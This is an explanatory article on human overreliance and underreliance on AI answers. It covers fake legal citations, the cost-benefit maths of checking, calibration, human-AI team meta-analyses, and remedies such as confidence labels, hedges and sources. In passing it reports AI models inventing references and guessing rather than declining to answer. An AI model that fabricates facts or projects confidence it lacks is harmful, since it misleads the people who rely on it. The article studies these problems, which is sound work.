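The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, people may be checking no more than before but have fewer invented cases to miss. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

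We can't calculate from these cases how often lawyers copy AI errors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI. The 2,334 cases would be about 0.2% of a million such filings, but about 12% of 20,000. Charlotin says the database doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. A case enters it only if someone notices the problem, a court addresses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. Lawyers who find an invented case and delete it before filing don't appear. The database also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

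Scientific papers offer a better denominator, because researchers can check their references directly. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated conservatively that AI had invented 146,932 references in papers from 2025. Only some of the 111 million references come from that year's papers, which implies that more than one in every 1,000 references in them was invented. Calculating a rate of overreliance would also require knowing how many invented references AI suggested in total, including those that researchers caught and removed.

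## Is it a mistake to copy from an AI that is usually right?

Someone who answers 70% of questions correctly on their own will do better by copying every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time. They will copy some errors, but far fewer than they would have made themselves, and they will save time. Checking everything is unrealistic. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

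On this view, researchers who plant errors in experiments mistake a good habit for overreliance. Participants have learned from experience that chatbots are usually right, so they trust one that has secretly been set to be wrong half the time. This is like turning half the signposts in a town the wrong way and concluding that drivers rely too much on signposts.

Copying from an AI that is usually right can be reasonable. Whether people should have checked an answer depends on how often the AI is normally wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much work it takes to check.

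### When checking pays

Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong. A check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error that is missed loses the user an hour. Checking an answer prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes, so copying without checking is the better choice. If the AI gets 20% of its answers wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 9.6 minutes, so checking is better. The break-even point is an error rate of about 10.4%.

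This calculation assumes every answer is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that half of the errors fall in a fifth of the answers, perhaps those about recent events. Out of 100 answers, those 20 would contain five errors in total, an error rate of 25%. Checking one of these takes 5 minutes and saves 12 on average. The other 80 answers have an error rate of about 6%, and checking one saves only 3 minutes on average.

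| What the user checks, out of 100 answers | Minutes spent checking | Errors left | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 600 | 600 |
| Everything | 500 | 2 | 120 | 620 |
| 20 answers at random | 100 | 8.4 | 504 | 604 |
| The 20 riskiest answers | 100 | 6 | 360 | 460 |

Compared with checking nothing, checking every answer wastes 20 minutes, while checking only the risky ones saves 140. Being able to tell which answers are risky is therefore much more useful here than being cautious about all of them.

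AI errors do cluster in practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI got only 46 of the 122 questions with low model confidence right. At that 62% error rate, a check in the example above would save about 30 minutes. But knowing which questions are risky doesn't give people the right answers. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to these questions, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance.

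The simple rule also assumes that catching an error saves all the time the error would have wasted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a fuller version in which the worker has to redo the task and may get it wrong. If redoing it takes 15 minutes and succeeds three-quarters of the time, catching an error saves 0.75 × 60 − 15 = 30 minutes instead of 60. Checking every answer then takes more time than it saves on average, even at a 20% error rate, but checking the riskiest fifth of the answers still saves time.

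Even a free check isn't worth making if the user would do the same thing whatever the result. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested language models, rather than people, on 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator's reliability. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of them. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs, even if it had been free.

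People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that making verification more worthwhile can reduce overreliance. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), notes that sources make checking easier, whereas explanations may only make an answer feel complete. If a link cuts the check in the example from 5 minutes to 2, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 4%.

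### How sure should someone who copies be?

A user who can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones should be equally confident in all of them, at a level that matches the AI's accuracy. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome, shows why. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the user reports confidence q in every answer, their expected score is:

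0.9 × (1 − q)² + 0.1 × q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.9)²

The score is lowest, and therefore best, when the user reports 90% confidence (q = 0.9), which gives 0.09. Reporting 100% raises it to 0.10, and reporting 70% raises it to 0.13. Varying the ratings without knowing which answers are wrong doesn't help either. A user who switches at random between 80% and 100% also scores 0.10.

The user who always reports 90% confidence has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but has made no mistake given what they know. So people in planted-error experiments aren't necessarily irrational if they are about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. They made a mistake only if they were more confident than the AI's accuracy justified.

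Even overconfidence may not be the user's fault. Someone who knows from experience that an assistant is right 90% of the time, and reports 90% confidence in an experiment where it is right 50% of the time, will look overconfident by 40 percentage points. But this can't explain all the overconfidence researchers have found. The people who solved law school problems with ChatGPT faced no planted errors, and they still overestimated both its score and their own.

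### When past accuracy is a poor guide

An AI's average accuracy may be a bad estimate of its accuracy on a particular question. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of everyday questions right but only 60% of questions about tax law, and one in ten of a user's questions is about tax law. Overall, the assistant answers about 95% of the user's questions correctly. A user who is 95% confident in every answer is well calibrated on average but overconfident by 35 percentage points on tax questions. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks, even when it was less accurate on them.

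Accuracy can also change without warning, for example when a company replaces the model or a user moves to a new subject. In the experiment with videos, average confidence hardly changed when the assistant went from mostly right to mostly wrong. A user who never checks is unlikely to notice such a change. Occasional checks can be worth more than the simple rule suggests, because they also help the user decide how to treat later answers. Someone who checks 20 answers and catches 80% of the errors would expect to find one or two if the AI's error rate is 10%, but about five if it has risen to 30%.

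Rare errors are also harder to spot. People searching for something rare, such as abnormal cells in blood samples, tend to say it is absent more often and miss more of it when it is present. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), detection also gets worse the longer people keep watch.

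If the catch rate in the first example falls from 80% to 50%, a check saves only 3 minutes, so there is more reason to copy. But a lower catch rate also makes it harder to assume that people who usually copy will notice when an answer looks wrong.

### Rejecting good advice

Underreliance is a problem too, and psychologists were studying it well before chatbots became common. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own.

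The model forecast better than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

In the first study, people who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 for those who hadn't. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

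These participants learned the true outcome after each practice forecast, which chatbot users often don't. The model also made sizeable errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, reports that the aversion disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller. So we shouldn't assume people would abandon a very accurate assistant after one mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. They moved their guesses 45% of the way to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

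Their confidence also rose more when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm (8.6 points on a 100-point scale) than when it was labeled as coming from people (4.5 points), though the advice was identical. In another experiment, 88% of people preferred to bet on an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% preferred it over their own.

People can prefer algorithms and still rely on them too little. When the advice came from an algorithm that used estimates from 314 people, Logg and colleagues calculated that participants should have adopted it completely, but they moved only 34% of the way toward it. A group of 70 experts, all national security professionals, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than 301 members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found something similar among tutors, who got 20.6% of questions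 wrong when the AI's suggestion was right, compared with 13.4% for people recruited online.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also found more underreliance than overreliance. Teams answering quiz questions missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from an AI's help, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer.

### Do people improve on the AI's answers?

The best-known summary of such experiments is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks could be compared:

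| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |

One study in the analysis shows the pattern on two tasks where the AI was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

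The result for fake reviews supports the case for copying, because anyone who copied every verdict would have scored 73%, the same as the AI. People can score lower than that only by overriding right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Overreliance can therefore explain why people with an AI fail to beat it, but not why they do worse. This reasoning probably applies to many of the losses in the analysis, since people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in over 95% of the systems.

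A user who can't tell when the AI is wrong gains nothing by following it only some of the time. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 20 of them. Someone who always sides with the AI gets 20 right, while someone who sides with it on 15 chosen at random gets 15 right on average.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it on the wrong occasions. If it were possible to know each time whether the person or the AI was right, a perfect judge would get all 30 answers right, or 25 if required to side with the AI exactly 15 times. The random chooser therefore loses 5 answers by following the AI too rarely and another 10 by following it on the wrong occasions.

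Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis wasn't generative, but newer results on generative AI look similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 such results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for a particular task.

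People using an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own outscored GPT-4o when they worked with it. The paper attributes such gains to people drawing out useful answers, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right extent, rather than passively adopting its answers.

Copying from an AI can also make a group's combined answer less accurate. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining human and AI diagnoses gave better results than using either alone. This worked because people and AI systems made different errors, which partly cancelled out. If the doctors had copied the AI, they would have repeated its errors instead of offsetting some of them.

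### What more accurate models change

With an error rate of 2%, the check in the first example takes 5 minutes and saves only about one minute on average. It would be worthwhile only if an error wasted more than five hours. Better models therefore make it more reasonable to copy short, everyday answers and to be more confident in them.

But people also give better models longer tasks. If a task has 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 40% of the finished results will contain at least one error. A long result also takes more time to check, and a mistake in it may do more harm. Models still differ widely in how often they guess rather than decline to answer, so a user can't assume that every new model is equally safe to copy.

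A more accurate AI can make the finished work worse. Suppose a worker can't spot the AI's errors. Working alone, they get a task right 75% of the time, take 10 minutes to do it and lose two hours if it goes wrong. If the AI is right 65% of the time, using it saves 10 minutes but loses an average of 12 through extra failures, so the worker does the task alone. If the AI improves to 70%, the extra failures take up only 6 minutes on average. The worker then switches to the AI and saves an average of 4 minutes, but the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

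An employer who loses much more than two hours from each failure would rather the worker hadn't switched. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that this conflict can arise even when workers are perfectly rational and know how accurate the AI is. They illustrate their model with data from one clinician, who diagnosed 17 of 38 cases entirely correctly alone. With AI, the clinician got 15 entirely correct and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but giving up some accuracy to save time is the kind of trade-off the model describes.

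*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) concludes that advice from an AI can lead a rational person to do less of their own research. Their final decision may be worse as a result, even though the effort they save leaves them better off overall.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse, although these results don't depend on it. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy hand over more work than they should. Under the simple rule, overconfident users also check too little. A user who thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time will skip a 5-minute check because it seems to save only 2.4 minutes on average. If the real error rate is 20%, the check would save 9.6 minutes, so the user loses an average of 4.6 minutes per answer by skipping it.

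## What brings confidence closer to accuracy?

Several remedies make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI, especially when warnings appear on answers that are likely to be wrong and those answers are easy to check. There is less evidence that these remedies make users' confidence match accuracy, because many researchers recorded which answers people accepted but not how sure people were.

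A good remedy makes people accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones, and it lowers their confidence mainly in the wrong ones. If someone accepts 100 answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time, a general warning that makes them reject a fifth at random would remove four errors but also 16 right answers. A warning that lowered their confidence in every answer equally could correct their overconfidence, but they still wouldn't know which answers to check.

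In Shaw and Nave's third study, pay combined with feedback made people reject more wrong answers, but chatbot users rarely get either. The remedies below change the AI's answer or how people receive it.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested a line of text stating that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. For each puzzle, people chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence label, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

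On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label fitted its advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven, the label was misleading because right advice came with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence. The label showed moderate confidence on the remaining five. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

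People mostly followed the AI's confidence labels. Fregosi and colleagues found that when people had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the odds of accepting its advice were 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one. When people had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, the odds of rejecting its advice were 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one. Odds above 1 mean that rejection was more common than acceptance, so a low-confidence label led most people to reject correct advice.

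Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but they tested discrimination. Their fitting labels separated right advice from wrong without a mistake, which would be an AUC of 1.0. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had AUCs of about 0.75, so a label based on real model confidence would probably help by less than these 20 points.

Participants rated advice as more useful when its label fitted (2.21 on a four-point scale) than when it didn't (2.09), and the researchers suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches. But the difference is tiny, and everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles could have caused it. People also rated their own confidence before and after the advice, but the researchers used those ratings only in a combined score, so we don't know whether the labels brought confidence closer to accuracy.

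### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

Labels can mislead, so it may help users to know how far to trust them. Two online experiments tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. Before seeing the AI's answer, they were right 65.1% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

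In the first experiment, people found it hard to notice when the AI's confidence was too high or too low. They accepted more wrong advice when it was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. Most people now recognised when the AI was miscalibrated. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than their counterparts in the first experiment. But they also rejected correct advice more often (80.4% of the time, up from 73.2%), and the AI improved their accuracy by only 8.0 points, not detectably different from the first experiment. People with the well-calibrated AI improved by 12.5 points.

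The warning may have been too strong. The researchers illustrated "overconfident" with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points, so people who took the example literally would have discounted the AI's confidence twice as much as they should. A milder warning might have led people to reject less good advice, but the experiment didn't test one. It also combined the warning with feedback, so we can't tell which made people more sceptical.

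People also trusted the AI's answers less, even though those answers were as accurate as before. They seem to have treated bad confidence ratings as a sign of bad answers, which would be sensible if the ratings came from a person.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This could help when the AI's confidence is accurate. But a user who is 60% sure, and right 60% of the time, would become overconfident by 15 points if the AI displayed an unjustified 90% and they moved halfway towards it.

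### Highlighting the doubtful part

A label covers a whole answer, but often only one figure in it is wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tried marking individual figures. Their participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

In the first experiment of a study that tried to reduce overreliance, 90 people compared vehicles using either a GPT-3.5 search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI users took 1.6 minutes per comparison, compared with 3.4 for the search engine users, and were about as accurate on four easy comparisons. On the fifth, the AI tended to report the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with its seats up instead of down, and only 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

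Nobody who received a wrong answer on that comparison asked again to check it. Most of those who sent a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question. The 11 AI users who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies and chose correctly. Splitting the question up seems to have avoided the error, though the users who did so may also have been more careful.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3, an older model whose internal probabilities the researchers could read. Some people saw figures in red when the model gave them a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the remaining figures in green. On the hard comparison, these were the results:

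| | Correct on the hard comparison |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was similar in all three groups, so the coloured highlighting didn't put people off good answers. On the hard comparison, 31 people with highlighting began by asking the AI to compare both cars at once, and 15 of them sent a meaningful follow-up query. On the easy comparison before it, only 5 of 24 did. People evidently checked because of the red figures, not because they had become more suspicious of everything.

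These conditions were close to ideal because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. The errors usually appeared in red, and asking again usually produced the right figure. In everyday use, a model may assign a high probability to a false figure or repeat the mistake when asked again. Even in this study, more than 40% of people shown the highlighting still chose the wrong car. The researchers asked people how reliable the tool was, but not how sure they were of each choice.

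### Hedged wording

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In 2023, Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and two colleagues tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of which were right and four wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). All participants could also consult any other source.

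| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two wordings, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

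Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, we can use the table to estimate how often people accepted its right and wrong answers. Without hedges, they accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%. These figures are rough because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not simple averages, but they suggest that the hedges led people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

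This is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. The explanation is probably that people could look things up. They reported more internet searches after first-person hedges, and a search can confirm a right answer as well as expose a wrong one. If people had been unable to search, random hedges might have made them guess.

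People's average confidence in their final answers hardly changed (4.30 without hedges, 4.34 with first-person ones), so any overconfidence shrank because they became more accurate. They were less sure of their answers after a hedged reply than after an unhedged one, but the hedges were random, so that drop didn't track the AI's errors.

The benefit should also be smaller with a better AI. If 95% of its answers are right, random hedges would lead people to check 19 right answers for every wrong one. In this experiment, people without the AI did slightly better than any group with it, and they took less time than people who saw unhedged answers. First-person hedges brought AI users roughly level with people who had no AI. They also made people less inclined to use the system in future, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

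Small changes in wording can decide whether people use an answer at all. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening of the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
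| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People treated "not 100% sure" almost as a refusal to answer, although someone who says it could be 95% sure. The word "maybe" may be part of the reason. A model that used this opening for answers with a 70% chance of being right would cause a lot of underreliance. The percentages for the listed phrases are all multiples of four, so each may come from only 25 responses, and the small differences between neighbouring phrases mean little.

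### Explanations and sources

Si and colleagues found that ChatGPT's explanations misled people when its verdict was wrong, while passages from Wikipedia helped a little. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources on the same people. Its 308 participants answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of whose answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-4o, three clickable sources, or both.

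| Theta's reply | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | 4.92 | 4.55 |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 5.47 | 5.26 |
| With sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| With both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 5.61 | 5.83 |

When people saw only Theta's answers, they accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers and feel more confident, both when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

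Sources worked better, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Acceptance of right answers rose by 6 points, which could be chance. Confidence rose by 0.95 points when Theta was right and by 0.51 when it was wrong. Sources therefore brought confidence more in line with accuracy, but they still made people more confident on questions where Theta had misled most of them.

Most people got this extra confidence without reading any sources. They opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. This was a favourable test because the sources were real and mostly accurate, yet most people who opened one when Theta was wrong still got the question wrong.

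Whether explanations should accompany sources depends on how often the AI is right. People answered correctly more often with sources alone than with both when Theta was wrong (31.8% against 23.1%), but less often when it was right (73.4% against 79.9%). If these rates stayed the same for a better AI, sources alone would give the higher overall score only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. With a good model of late 2026, people would score higher with both, but they would catch fewer of its errors.

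Explanations can help when they make an error easy to see. Theta wrongly stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so a reader could see that the share is about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this, and people accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

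This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits. *Is That Clear?* cites a study of explanations by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for this idea. An explanation that lets users check an answer with a short division instead of a search lowers that effort, but one that adds a paragraph of plausible facts doesn't, because each fact needs its own search.

### Making people think first

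Another approach is to require some effort from people before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such measures "cognitive forcing functions" and found that they can reduce overreliance on AI. But as *Is That Clear?* notes in its review of this research, people rate these measures less favourably. That matters outside the laboratory, where people can switch to an assistant that doesn't slow them down.

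Answering first doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive AI. Everyone in the experiments with logic puzzles and city photographs answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they still followed some of it when it was wrong. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much more of it people would have accepted if they hadn't already answered.

Thinking first might also keep confidence closer to accuracy, since Cheatle and Banks found that the two matched best among people who made diagnostic decisions without AI support. But they describe underconfidence as a known cause of automation bias. People who doubt their own judgement have more reason to defer to a machine, so a remedy that lowers self-confidence could make them accept more wrong answers.

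It may be better to correct people's confidence in themselves, whether it is too high or too low. One series of studies compared three ways of doing this and then had people make decisions with an AI. The corrections improved the joint performance of people and AI, and made people's reliance on the AI more rational in some respects, but not all.

### When the assistant asks questions

Assistants increasingly ask users what they want before answering. These questions also make people stop and think, but about their preferences rather than whether the answer is right. In November 2026, *Is That Clear?* reported an experiment on the effects of such questions, in which 180 people each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

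Two of the three replies each broke one of the stated requirements. In one scenario, the user needed a new smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, respect that choice, and then recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People could find the mistake by comparing the reply with the list of requirements beside it.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
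|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using a sound reply (0–100) | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| Confidence in using a flawed reply (0–100) | 56.8 | 63.1 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both sound and flawed replies. People spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, instead of 81, and felt less need to double-check. Their confidence in sound replies rose by about 8 points. Their confidence in flawed replies rose by 6 points, but that rise could be due to chance.

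Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant fit its replies to people's preferences. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% to 11% of replies. But that doesn't explain why people missed more errors in the parts the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere, and their confidence was 7 points higher in the first group. People may have assumed that once they had settled a detail with the assistant, it had dealt with everything related to that detail.

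In one respect, these people did better than most of the participants in earlier experiments. Even without questions, they were 13 points less confident in flawed replies than in sound ones. They had what they needed to spot the errors in front of them. When the researchers tried out two kinds of mistake on 21 people beforehand, six found the broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a linked source. Confidence seems more likely to follow accuracy when people can check an answer against something they already have. (The question asked how confident people were in using the reply as it stood, so someone who spotted an error and asked for a correction could honestly give a low rating.)

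Asking follow-up questions doesn't reliably bring users' confidence closer to accuracy either. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence changed in 27, rising in 19 and falling in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, which is weak evidence that it was right.

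Asking users questions about the reasoning may help more. *Is That Clear?* cites work by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which people became better at recognising flawed claims when an AI framed its explanations as questions.

### What developers ask of their models

Microsoft recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…" in its design guidance, citing the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them on the system's actual users.

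Other developers have included related aims in their guidelines for model behavior. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also distinguishes reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write, from dependence that isn't in their interest. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes honesty and transparency among its five main values, along with human agency.

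None of the experiments described here tested whether these policies change what users accept or how sure they are. For the policies to have that effect, the model would have to detect when it is likely to be wrong, flag this in words that people interpret correctly, and give them a practical way to check. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed often in Artificial Analysis' test, so a written commitment to honesty doesn't guarantee the first two. An experiment could randomly assign people to use the same model with or without instructions based on these policies, and record what they accept and how sure they are.

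### The remedies compared

A dash means the experiments above give no separate result. The rows come from different tasks and models, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label that fits the answer, compared with a misleading one | Fewer | More | – |
| Warning that the AI is overconfident, with practice feedback | Fewer | Fewer | – |
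| Red highlighting of doubtful figures | Fewer | About the same | – |
| First-person hedges | Fewer | About the same | Same on average, while accuracy rose |
| Explanations | More | More | Higher whether the AI was right or wrong |
| Sources | Fewer | Possibly more | Higher in both cases, but more so when the AI was right |
| Forced thinking | Fewer | – | – |
| Clarifying questions | More | More | Higher for sound replies, possibly for flawed ones too |
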